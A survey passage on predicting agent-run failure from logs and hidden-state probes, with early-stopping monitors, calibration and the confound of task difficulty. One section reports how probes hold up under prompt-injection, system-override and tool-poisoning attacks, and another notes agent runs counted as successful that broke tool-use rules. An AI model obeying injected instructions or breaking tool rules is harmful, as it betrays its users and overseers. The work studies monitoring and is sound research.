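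Bootstrapping trains the estimate at each step to match the estimate at the next one, and only the last estimate to match the real outcome. It relies on the fact that today's value is the average of the values that could follow:

$$q_t = \mathbb{E}[\,q_{t+1} \mid h_t\,]$$

The next estimate combines information from many runs, so it is a less noisy target than a single pass or fail. But if it is wrong, training passes the error back to earlier steps. None of the early-stopping systems described below uses bootstrapping.

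### What a sharp drop means

Suppose engineers restart a failed coding run 20 times from each of four saved points.

| Restart after | Successes out of 20 | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | 16 | 0.80 |
| Step 4 | 15 | 0.75 |
| Step 5 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Step 6 | 5 | 0.25 |

The fall from 0.75 to 0.20 is about four standard errors, while the other two changes are well within the noise. Something at step 5 removed most of this run's chance of success. The value after step 4 is an average over everything the agent might do next. Suppose it edits the right file four times in five, which leads to a value of 0.89, and otherwise edits the wrong one, which leads to a value of 0.20. The average is then 0.75. The drop therefore measures how much worse step 5 went than this agent's average next step.

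A drop in value isn't always the agent's fault, because something in the environment can also make success less likely. In the failed migration, restarts from copies of the real database would show a drop at step 4, even though the agent acted reasonably. A forecaster that works from the text would show the drop only 30 steps later, when the missing-column error appears.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Error Frontier*, made such measurements on real runs. For each of 15 ALFWorld tasks that a 1.7-billion-parameter model sometimes completed, they chose one failed run and restarted it 16 times from every fifth action. The chance of finishing varied along each run and dropped at different stages in different runs. This fits the evidence that an agent's first serious mistake can come late.

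The individual drops are much less certain. Even if the true value stayed at 0.3 throughout a run, the largest of ten measured drops would average about 25 points because of noise. Hu and colleagues checked for this by using half of the restarts to locate the largest drop and the other half to measure it. The average drop was then 5.8 points, with an interval from −8.3 to 20.8, so it may be zero. The values also had to decline eventually, because replayed actions counted toward each run's limit of 50, so an agent restarted after action 45 had only five left. Even this small experiment took more than 60,000 extra actions.

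### Five questions about the same prefix

Authors use names such as "process reward model" and "progress model" loosely, and systems with similar names can answer different questions.

| Kind of model | Question about the prefix | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Value estimator | Will this run succeed? | Final outcomes or restarts |
| Short-range warning | Will it fail within the next few steps? | Final outcome and length of the run |
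| Process reward model | Was the latest step a good one? | People or a judge model |
| Progress estimator | How much of the work is done? | Intermediate tests |
| Key-step classifier | Has the run already made its decisive mistake? | Annotated finished runs |

These estimates can conflict. At step 20 of the shop agent's run, the value is low, but a progress estimator based on the agent's own tests would give a high score because those tests pass. A process reward model might also give each well-written function a high score.

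*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models judge single steps. Two people labelled the steps in each of 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or wrong, and they agreed on 89.1% of the 8,509 steps. The neutral label covers reasonable exploration that makes no progress. Once a step was wrong, every later step that depended on it also counted as wrong until the agent corrected the error or moved on to something unrelated.

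DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the final human labels on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps. The annotators had seen these models' labels as a reference, which if anything should have raised agreement. Labeling every step correct would have matched roughly 60%, based on the benchmark's published averages. Fan and colleagues found that the 20 models they tested were biased towards positive labels and often confused exploration with error.

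Counting correct steps would not measure value, even if every step were labeled perfectly. On one of the four benchmarks, a test of tool use, 64.3% of the steps in failed runs were correct. The smallest agent in the study succeeded least often but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it gave up early on hard tasks and so had less time to make mistakes.

### Labels for web agents

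In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) had a judge model find the first critical error that the agent never corrected, and labelled only the prefixes from that point on as heading for failure. They object to labelling every prefix with the final outcome because this marks the early steps of a failed run as failing, even though those steps are often good and also occur in successful runs. On 150 runs that people also labelled, 80.0% of the judge's choices fell within one step of the human choice.

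The objection holds if the label is meant to show whether a run has already gone wrong, because a failure label on a good first step is then false. The label is still fine as a sample of the value. If six of ten runs that begin the same way fail, their labels average to 0.4, which is the correct probability of success. Key-step labels also have a problem, because they depend on what happens later. The same mistake is labeled decisive if the agent never notices it and harmless if it does.

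Pan and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 2,183 runs by five models, using counts of repeated actions and errors along with the agent's consistency when asked the same question several times. Its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84 on one benchmark and between 0.74 and 0.85 on the other, compared with 0.54 to 0.69 for stated confidence. These figures compare prefixes rather than whole runs, and the failing prefixes all come from the later parts of failed runs, so a predictor scores somewhat higher just by detecting that a run has gone on for a while. Pan and colleagues contrast their approach with Web-Shepherd, a process reward model that scores a web agent's individual steps.

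*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still uses the final outcome, but its monitor estimates the chance that a run will fail within a chosen number of further steps. Longer horizons gave earlier warnings but did not always catch more failures, because prefixes far from any visible trouble were then also labelled as leading to failure. With alarm thresholds set to allow false alarms on about 10% of successful runs, the monitor caught between 56.1% and 93.0% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. In one example, the alarm came at step 13 of a run that failed at step 20. With a short horizon, the task is partly to predict when a run will end, which is easier than predicting whether it will succeed or fail.

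Huang and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge prefixes without training it on past runs. It did far worse than their monitor and no better than a simple statistical check for unusual activity. They separately checked customer-service runs against five rules for using the tools. Of the 265 runs that the benchmark marked as successful, 21 broke at least one rule. A value estimator trained on those outcomes would learn that a run can break these rules and still succeed.

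*AgentForesight* (2026) comes closest to a plain alarm. After each step of a multi-agent run, its 7-billion-parameter model either lets the run continue or raises an alarm. The model was trained on runs with annotated decisive errors. In a published example, a search agent returns the wrong town at step 3 and the manager agent accepts it. The model raises the alarm at step 5, while two larger general-purpose models miss the error or put it in the wrong place. *Dream2Discern* (2026) uses annotated errors to choose which prefixes of failed runs to train on, but its model still predicts the final outcome. The training set contains equal numbers of successes and failures, so the model's scores need recalibrating before they can be used as probabilities.

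### Stopping runs early

Stopping runs that are forecast to fail saves money if the forecast is accurate enough. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) reduced each run to a sequence of activities, such as searching or editing, and built a small map of which activity follows which. A classifier then predicted the run's outcome from how often the run visited each point on the map, how long its messages were there, and how surprising its moves were. On complete runs, the AUROC was 0.941 for the telecom tasks of τ²-bench and 0.799 for SWE-agent, a coding agent.

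The signal was weaker partway through a run, when the run could still be stopped. A quarter of the way through SWE-agent's runs, the AUROC was about 0.66. Cho and colleagues also built a simple alarm that went off, on average, 32% of the way through. Its F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were right, was 0.904. But 84.3% of those runs failed, so flagging every run would have scored 0.914. The published figures imply that the alarm also went off in roughly 84% of the successful runs, which makes it nearly useless for deciding whether to stop a run.

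*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stops agent runs early to make benchmarks cheaper to run. It labels every prefix of a run with the run's final outcome and trains two classifiers on them, one to predict success and the other failure. A run ends when either classifier is confident enough, and its prediction replaces the real result in the benchmark score. In one 45-step run, the agent made the correct one-line fix at step 23 and spent the remaining steps testing it.

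Stopping runs early when a classifier was confident enough in its prediction eliminated 13% to 26% of steps, depending on the benchmark, and 89% to 97% of the predictions were right. On SWE-bench Verified, this method stopped about 35% of runs early and changed agents' scores by an average of 1.1 percentage points. Failure was usually easier to recognise than success. On Toolathlon, the success classifier almost never reached the confidence needed to stop a run.

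Shi and colleagues tested on agents that were absent from the training data, but the training data did include other agents' runs on the same tasks. That is reasonable for a benchmark, whose tasks don't change, but it is weaker evidence of how well the predictor would work on a new task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues argue that a predictor can look good largely because it has learned which tasks are hard. A wrong prediction also does less harm on a benchmark, where it only shifts a score slightly, than in a run someone is waiting for, where stopping the run loses the work.

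Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) designed the monitor in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* for that harder case. It is a 0.6-billion-parameter language model that reads the task and the agent's last eight steps. They trained it on three kinds of target: the final outcome, the share of the task's failing tests that the current code would pass, and pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task at a similar stage. The pairs train it to recognize more than which tasks are hard. It raises no alarm in the first 20 steps because its estimates there were too noisy.

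The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified with the threshold set so that the monitor stops about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. All the training runs came from Qwen3.6-27B.

| Agent | Failing runs caught | Stopped runs that were failures | Tokens saved | Saved by step count alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.7% | 88.2% | 15.7% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30.5% | 76.1% | 20.4% | 11.4% |
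| Gemma 4 31B | 27.2% | 82.1% | 14.6% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.7% | 69.8% | 16.0% | 12.0% |

The last column comes from a rule that stops any run after a set number of steps. At least for these agents, that rule achieves more than half of the monitor's saving without a learned model, because failed runs tend to be longer. The monitor saves more mostly because it stops runs sooner. For Qwen3.5-9B, it caught the same share of failures as the step rule but saved more tokens. Even at this cautious setting, the monitor missed at least 65% of failing runs, and up to 30% of the runs it stopped would have succeeded.

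Wang and colleagues also tried restarting the stopped runs. With a looser threshold and a monitor trained for the purpose, restarting Qwen3.6-27B from scratch raised its success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%. Offering the new run the old run's code edits, which it could apply or ignore, raised the rate to 71.8% but used 43.8% more tokens than running each task once. The new run did not see the old run's reasoning, which Wang and colleagues had found could make an agent repeat the same mistakes.

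### Forecasts that should not drift

A correct value estimate has no predictable trend. If a developer knows that the estimate will fall by ten points on average by step 20, it is already ten points too high. This follows from the equation behind bootstrapping, so the average estimate over a set of runs should equal their success rate at every stage.

The self-assessments in Kaddour and colleagues' study fail this test badly. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate started far above its success rate, fell below it during the work and ended far above it again. Correct estimates would have averaged close to that rate throughout. The test must include runs that have already ended, because if successful runs finish early, those still going at step 40 are mostly failures and their average value should be lower.

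A forecaster that always gives the overall success rate passes the test, because its forecasts never drift, but it doesn't help in choosing which run to stop. A good score has to reward forecasts for being informative as well as honest. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) defines a proper scoring rule as one under which a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting its actual estimate of the probability. Squared error is proper, but absolute error isn't, because it rewards exaggeration. If the true probability is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected error of only 0.30.

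Raghu and colleagues extend this to whole runs. If $F_t$ is the forecast at step $t$ and $S$ is a proper score, they add up the scores of all the forecasts against the final outcome:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, S(F_t, Y)$$

The weights $w_t$ are positive and fixed in advance, and by default they are larger for earlier steps. If $S$ is strictly proper, the true values $q_1, \dots, q_T$ are provably the only forecasts that get the best expected score. Scoring only the last forecast, or the average of all the forecasts, doesn't guarantee this.

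In 201 runs of Gemma 4 31B on τ²-bench, the agent's stated confidence was nearly always 90%, 95% or 100%. Recalibrating these numbers against actual outcomes changed the AUROC by 0.010 but improved the logarithmic score by 5.67 nats. Before recalibration, the forecasts scored far worse than giving the overall success rate every time. Afterwards, they scored better than that by 0.008, so the recalibrated numbers were well calibrated but contained almost no information about which runs would fail. The 5.67 figure depends on how the implementation caps the penalty for a 100% forecast on a run that fails, which is otherwise unlimited under the logarithmic score.

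Runs without an outcome are harder to score. In a second experiment, 145 of 308 WebShop runs hit the step limit before the agent finished. Raghu and colleagues can correct for this when the limit is unrelated to how the run was going. A monitor that stops runs because they look bad breaks that assumption, and it also prevents developers from seeing whether those runs would have failed. To keep checking such a monitor, a developer has to let some of the flagged runs continue.

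### When the agent changes

A value is defined for a particular agent, so an estimator can become outdated when developers update the model or the software around it (the harness). In Cho and colleagues' tests on τ²-bench, the average AUROC was 0.877 when the predictor was trained on the same model's runs and 0.786 when it was trained on another model's. On TerminalBench, EarlyEval's recommended settings saved 25.4% of steps when the model was absent from the training data, but only 17.7% when the harness was absent. The classifiers learn from how an agent's steps appear in the log, which depends on the harness.

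Improvement alone can change where an agent fails. In failed runs, Hu and colleagues identified the points where the agent most favoured a different action from the one it had taken. As training went on, these points moved later in seven of eight settings. They read this as a sign that the agents had mastered the early steps, though the mix of tasks the agents still failed had also changed. An estimator that had learned to detect early problems would miss more of these later failures.

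A predictor's calibration can get worse even when only the tasks are new. The predictor in *Divergent Paths* (2026) stops a run once it gives either success or failure a probability above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, at least 80% of these early predictions should be right if the predictor is well calibrated, but the reported accuracies on held-out tasks were 74% and 77%.

The estimator is also subject to distribution shift. It learns from prefixes that past agents reached, so when an agent gets into an unusual state, its prefix has few close matches in the training data, and this is when the forecast matters most. Acting on the forecasts shifts the distribution of prefixes further. For example, if a monitor restarts runs but keeps edits from an earlier attempt, many of the runs it then judges begin with leftover edits, which none of its original training runs did. The remedy, as in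 DAgger, is to keep collecting and labelling runs from the current system.

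## Probing hidden activations to forecast failure

Most forecasters trained to predict failure work from a run's log. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can also record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Okcu and colleagues trained probes on activations to recover facts about a grid, such as an agent's position. The same method can predict whether a run will fail.

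### How a linear probe works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, called a hidden state, which becomes the input to the next layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's hidden state.

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, built probes for agents as follows.

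1. Choose a token and a layer. They took the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action in each round. They tried several layers, picked one for each model (layer 20 for Qwen-2.5-7B) and kept it fixed.
2. Label each hidden state with the final outcome of its run, 1 for failure and 0 for success.
3. Divide the tasks into groups, with all runs of a task in the same group, and score each group with a probe trained on the others. Otherwise, the probe could do well by recognising tasks it had already seen fail.
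4. Rescale the numbers in the hidden state to a common range, then fit a logistic regression that predicts the labels from them.

For a new run, the probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into an estimated probability of failure. It is called linear because it uses a weighted sum. If such a simple formula predicts well, the activations must already contain the information in an accessible form. Each round has its own probe, trained only on runs still going at that point.

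### What activations can add to the text

When a model writes a token, most of the detail in the hidden state is lost. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), probes on hidden states classified candidate answers as valid or invalid with 66% accuracy on average, while the models' written judgements were right only 50% of the time.

A probe can detect how a particular model has processed the text, including signs that the task is beyond the model's ability, but it can't detect facts about the environment that the text doesn't reveal. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* that a hidden state is a deterministic function of the text so far. In the example of 100 shop runs with identical contexts, the activations would also be identical, so no probe could separate the runs with a currency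 column from those without one.

### Single chains of reasoning

Researchers tried such forecasts on mathematics problems before trying them on agents. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to predict whether a model would succeed from its hidden state at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three sets of problems, balanced so that each model solved half. The network's predictions were 60% to 76% accurate. BERT, an older language model trained to make the same prediction from the text alone, reached 54% to 69%.

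The probe's advantage ranged from 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points, but these figures appear to come from the best of 33 layers, which would favour the probe. Before the model begins its solution, both methods can only be predicting how hard the problem is for it. Even so, on olympiad problems the probe did no better after Llama had finished its solution (75.9%) than before it began (76.4%).

Reasoning models often reach several tentative answers before settling on one. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the models' reasoning at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" and had another model mark each intermediate answer as right or wrong. They then trained probes to predict these marks from the last layer's hidden state at the end of each piece. Across six models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, the AUROC was mostly above 0.7. It exceeded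 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on contest problems, although that test had only 25 problems.

For an 8-billion-parameter model on the MATH dataset, the probe was about 65% accurate when the model was a tenth of the way towards an answer and 79% accurate once the model had written it. About 77% of the model's intermediate answers were right, so always guessing "right" would have been nearly as accurate. The probe's AUROC of 0.84 is better evidence that it detected something.

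Subhnil and colleagues checked how much of this signal is also in the text. They trained a probe on 144,000 attempts at hard mathematics problems by each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The probe, a small transformer, read the hidden states of successive steps and predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used 11 text features, such as how often the model backtracked and how long its sentences were, reached 0.78 and 0.77.

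The gap of less than 0.04 is statistically clear, but it is below the 0.05 threshold that Subhnil and colleagues set in advance for concluding that the probe uses information in the hidden states. Adding the probe's score to the text features still raised their AUROC by about 0.04, so the probe provides some information that the text features don't.

### Predicting a failure and finding its cause

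A probe that predicts a wrong answer doesn't necessarily show where the reasoning went wrong. To locate the error, Subhnil and colleagues resumed failed attempts from many points, usually eight times each. More than half of the attempts had almost no chance of success from the start. Some could still have succeeded at the last point tested. The rest reached a step after which hardly any continuation succeeded.

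With the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe missed about 80% of the hopeless attempts, meaning that it gave their final answers at least a 50% chance of being right. It missed a similar share of the attempts that a single step had ruined, but only 47% of those that were still recoverable. These high miss rates are compatible with good calibration because only about 17% of all attempts failed. A stricter cut-off would catch more failures but also flag more correct answers.

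A second probe used the same hidden states but was trained partly on the success rates of the resumed attempts. It reversed the pattern, rating ruined attempts as less likely to be right than recoverable ones. The ranking of different kinds of failure therefore depends on the probe's training.

Subhnil and colleagues also trained a probe to find the step that ruined a finished attempt. For the smaller model, the probe came within two steps of the correct one in 46.3% of 2,289 cases, compared with 46.9% for a rule that always chose a point a fixed fraction of the way through the attempt. The probe didn't beat this rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging five probes beat it by 2.6 points under one of two training settings, so there may be a weak signal. For the larger model, a different kind of probe scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

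These results don't rule out a better probe. The labels for the ruinous step come from only a few continuations per point. An indexing error also shifted the positions at which the probes read the hidden states, and in about half of the attempts the reading for the final step came from an earlier step.

### Forecasts from the first round of an agent's run

Ruan and colleagues tested their probes on WebShop and on TextCraft, a game in which an agent crafts an item by following multi-step recipes. They recorded 800 runs for each combination of environment and model. After one round of TextCraft, the probes' AUROC was 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. On WebShop, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third, while the AUROC for Llama-3.2-3B stayed near chance for the first two rounds.

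For comparison, they trained a classifier on what an outside observer could record, including token probabilities, text length and the number of error messages. This classifier was barely better than chance after the first round and became informative only around the third or fourth round.

Run length can't inflate these AUROCs, because each one compares runs at the same round. They may partly reflect task difficulty, because after one action most of the context is still the task description. Training and testing on different tasks stops a probe from relying on memorised tasks, but the probe can still learn what hard tasks have in common. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore re-tested hidden-state probes on repeated runs of the same task.

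### A cascade of thresholds

Ruan and colleagues used their probes to stop runs early. Each time a monitor checks a run, it could stop one that would have succeeded. If each of two checks wrongly flags 2% of successful runs, the monitor stops 2% of them in total if both checks flag the same runs, and 4% if they flag different ones.

Their system checks a run after each of the first six rounds and stops it if the probe's score is above that round's threshold. The user chooses what share of successful runs must survive all six checks. The system then tries 46,656 ways of dividing the permitted losses of successful runs among the rounds. It picks the one that saves the most on a separate set of tasks while keeping the share that survives two percentage points above the target. This lets it allow most of the losses in rounds where the probe is most reliable and skip the check in rounds where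 the probe is close to chance.

The table shows the share of generated tokens saved when the target was to keep 90% or 95% of successful runs. These figures come from the probe combined with the observable features, though the probe alone did about as well.

| Environment and model | One check, keep 90% | Cascade, keep 90% | Cascade, keep 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% |
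| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% |

With the 95% target, the classifier that used only observable features saved 9.9% of tokens for Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, compared with 41.6% for the probe.

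Saving computation this way also loses some successful runs. If an agent succeeds in half of its runs, keeping 90% of the successes lowers its success rate from 50% to 45%, unless the saved computation is used for further attempts, which Ruan and colleagues didn't test. The average share of successful runs kept was always close to the target, but when they repeated one TextCraft experiment with 20 random divisions of the tasks, up to four of the 20 results fell below it.

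A firm guarantee takes more data. If the system keeps a share $\rho$ of successful runs, the chance that it keeps $n$ in a row is $\rho^n$. To show with 95% confidence that it keeps at least 98%, a developer needs $0.98^n \le 0.05$, which means 149 successful runs with none lost. Showing at the same confidence that it keeps at least 99% takes 299. An agent that succeeds a quarter of the time needs about 600 runs to produce 149 successes.

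The cascade rarely intervenes when successes are scarce. On ALFWorld, where Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in only 106 of 477 attempts, the probe's AUROC was 0.76, but the cascade saved just 2% to 4% of tokens.

### Probes against calibrated token probabilities

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) compares probes with stronger measures based on token probabilities. Three coding models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters attempted tasks in Bash (a command line), SQL (a database language) and Python, with up to ten turns per task. The action probe averages the last layer's hidden states at the end of each action, compresses the result and applies logistic regression. The second method, latent dynamics, uses 28 measures of how the hidden states change during a run.

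The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three models. HTC is the method that reduces a run's token probabilities to 48 numbers.

| Method | Bash | SQL | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| HTC | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Latent dynamics | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Action probe | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The action probe beat HTC in eight of the nine combinations of model and task type. Latent dynamics was no better than HTC on average, so access to activations alone was not enough to beat it. The probe's advantage is in ranking runs. Average token probability, once calibrated, had the smallest average calibration error of the four methods, even though it hardly separated successes from failures.

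Mammen and colleagues suggest using the action probe to catch failures before an action takes effect. Their experiment doesn't test this, because each score combines the actions of a finished run.

### Decoding the failing step

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to locate the mistake in failed runs by teams of agents. They gave the transcripts to small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and asked them to identify the earliest step that caused the failure. A linear probe then scored the model's hidden state at the end of each step, and the researchers chose the step with the highest score.

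On transcripts averaging nine steps, the best of three prompting methods found the right step 11% to 24% of the time, depending on the model, and the probes found it 37% to 48%. On transcripts averaging 29 steps, the ranges were 4% to 18% for prompting and 18% to 29% for probes. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models' activations contain more information about the failure than their answers do.

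Some of the gap may instead come from training, since the probes learned from labelled examples and the prompted models got none. The probes may also have learned where in a transcript mistakes usually occur, and the comparison doesn't include a position-based rule like the one Subhnil and colleagues' probes failed to beat. The percentages imply test sets of only 63 and 28 transcripts. Zheng and colleagues also don't explain how they chose which of each model's many probes to report, and picking the best after seeing the test results would inflate the scores.

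Two larger models, prompted without a probe, did better than any of the small models' probes. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52% of the short transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39% of the long ones.

### Decodable information may go unused

Papers on probes often fail to distinguish three claims: that a probe can decode the outcome from the activations, that the model uses this information, and that the probe will work on other kinds of tasks or other models. A high AUROC on held-out tasks of the same kind supports only the first claim.

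Zhang and colleagues argue that reasoning models don't fully use what they encode about correctness. They stopped an 8-billion-parameter model as soon as it reached an answer that the probe rated at least 85% likely to be right. This reduced the number of tokens by about 24% and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. The model evidently keeps writing when it could stop, but this may simply be because it was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long chains of reasoning.

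A more direct test is to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a linear probe detected faulty reasoning with an AUROC of 0.95, and 0.79 at the first step, before any error appeared in the text. Four attempts to use this signal to correct the errors failed. In one, the researchers replaced hidden states in faulty reasoning with those from correct reasoning, and accuracy fell to zero because the output became incoherent. They conclude that the signal is a symptom of errors and not a means of controlling them. But an intervention that makes the output incoherent is weak evidence about whether the model normally uses the signal.

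Zheng and colleagues had more success using attention heads, the parts of a model that draw information from earlier text. They found heads that tended to focus on the failing step, took a vote among them to choose a step, and pushed the model's output towards the winning step. This beat the best prompting method for all seven models on both sets of transcripts. The information in these heads can therefore improve the model's answer when researchers use it to steer the output, though they needed labelled examples to find the right heads. The result doesn't show that the model was using this information before they intervened.

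A monitor only needs the outcome to be decodable from the model's activations, even if the model doesn't use that information. The model's use of it matters if we hope the agent will notice its own mistakes when prompted to look for them.

### New tasks and hostile conditions

Zhang and colleagues found that probes transferred well between similar tasks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on school mathematics had an AUROC of 0.80 on the harder MATH problems, compared with 0.84 for a probe trained on those problems. On logic puzzles, its AUROC was 0.56, compared with 0.67 for a probe trained on the puzzles. A probe trained on logic puzzles ranked answers to contest mathematics as well as one trained on contest mathematics, but it was less well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.31 instead of 0.10.

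*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a broader test in which probes for each of 25 reasoning tasks distinguished failed hidden states from those classed as "recovering". When applied to a different task, the probes beat chance in 587 of 600 pairings for both models tested. The mean AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.71 between tasks of the same type and 0.65 between tasks of different types. Transfer to and from arithmetic was weaker, at 0.55 to 0.63. The tasks seem to share a weak signal.

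Attacks can change an agent's inputs more than a new task does. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes on ordinary runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The probes used the hidden state just before a tool call to predict whether the call would be wrong. The researchers then tested the probes under three kinds of attack, including prompt injection, which hides hostile instructions in data that the agent reads. Each table cell gives the probe's AUROC, followed by the AUROC of the tool call's average token entropy.

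| Condition | GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.62 / 0.80 | 0.70 / 0.74 |
| Prompt injection | 0.68 / 0.72 | 0.64 / 0.82 | 0.70 / 0.76 |
| System override | 0.62 / 0.71 | 0.58 / 0.78 | 0.43 / 0.76 |
| Tool poisoning | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.64 / 0.80 | 0.73 / 0.76 |

Under the system override attack, the probe for the largest model was worse than chance, while entropy remained about as informative as before. After Bhandari and Lingthep corrected for the number of comparisons, the differences were significant only in this case. The cause is unknown. The other two attacks hardly affected the probes, so a probe trained on ordinary runs doesn't always fail under attack.

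The probes also scored below entropy without an attack, but Mammen and colleagues' action probe clearly beat average token probability. The studies differ in several ways. Bhandari and Lingthep predicted whether a single call would match the benchmark's reference. Their probe made its prediction before the model wrote the call, whereas they calculated entropy from the finished call. They also had only 1,027 training examples across three models. Entropy may well be better at detecting a doubtful call than at predicting the outcome of a whole run.

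### Access to the activations

A probe trained on one model doesn't generally work on another. The models' hidden states may differ in length, and even if the lengths match, the same position may represent different things. Ruan and colleagues trained new probes for every combination of model and environment, and they advise refreshing the probes and thresholds on newly labelled runs when conditions change.

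Running a trained probe takes very little computation. Mammen and colleagues put it at fewer than 330,000 arithmetic operations, a tiny fraction of what the model needs to write an action. Getting the activations is harder, because fast inference software usually discards them. In the studies of agents, researchers recovered them afterwards by passing the recorded text through the model again. Ruan and colleagues note that vLLM, a widely used inference program, can now extract hidden states during a run, but only by writing them to storage and turning off one of its speed optimisations.

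Outside users of closed models such as Claude and GPT can't probe activations, because they receive only text and, at most, some token probabilities. The companies that run these models could train probes on them. Outsiders can instead have an open model read a closed agent's transcript and probe the open model, much as Zheng and colleagues did with recorded runs. This probe measures how the open model processes the transcript, so it misses whatever the agent's own activations would have revealed.

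## Whether predictors detect failing runs or only hard tasks

A predictor can have a high AUROC without using any information from the runs it scores. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from SWE-bench Verified that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor could get a high AUROC on these runs by giving every run of the first task a failure risk of 0.1 and every run of the second a risk of 0.9.

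The 20 runs include ten failures and ten successes, which makes 100 pairs of one failed and one successful run.

| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Ranked correctly (ties count half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second task | First task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| First task | Second task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| First task | First task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Second task | Second task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 |

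The total is 90 out of 100, so the AUROC is 0.90. Within either task, though, the AUROC is 0.50, because all ten of its runs get the same score. The predictor could help someone decide which task to give the agent, but not which run to stop.

### Pooled and within-task AUROC

Pooled AUROC uses every pair of a failed and a successful run. Within-task AUROC uses only pairs in which the same model attempted the same task. If $w$ is the share of all pairs that come from the same model and task, then

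$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

where $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the AUROC over the remaining pairs. In the example, $w$ is 0.18, but it shrinks as a benchmark gets more tasks. In the data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, it is at most 0.00068. A predictor that went from guessing to perfect accuracy within tasks would then raise its pooled AUROC by only 0.0003, so pooled AUROC is almost useless for measuring this ability.

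The main baseline is a difficulty oracle, which scores each run by the same model's failure rate on the same task. For the pooled score, that rate excludes the run being scored. The table compares the oracle with predictors that read up to the first 20 turns of a run.

| Source of runs | Runs | Tasks | Models | Oracle, pooled | Predictor, pooled | Predictor, within task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
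| SWE-agent (coding) | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 | 0.945 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.52–0.65 |
| SWE-rebench (coding) | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1 | 0.974 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
| LiveClawBench (assistant tasks) | 6,834 | 134 | 17 | 0.894 | 0.73–0.75 | 0.50–0.54 |

The oracle's within-task AUROC is 0.50, since it doesn't use any information from the run. It also needs the results of other attempts, which don't exist for a new task. Weaker estimates of difficulty are available before a run starts. On LiveClawBench, the task's difficulty tier and subject area gave a pooled AUROC of 0.83, better than the predictors that use the run. On the two sets of coding tasks, the issue text and repository name gave only about 0.60.

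The same confound exists outside coding. On τ²-bench's customer-service tasks, an oracle based on a task's other runs had a pooled AUROC between 0.75 and 0.90, depending on the agent and domain.

### Published monitors on repeated runs

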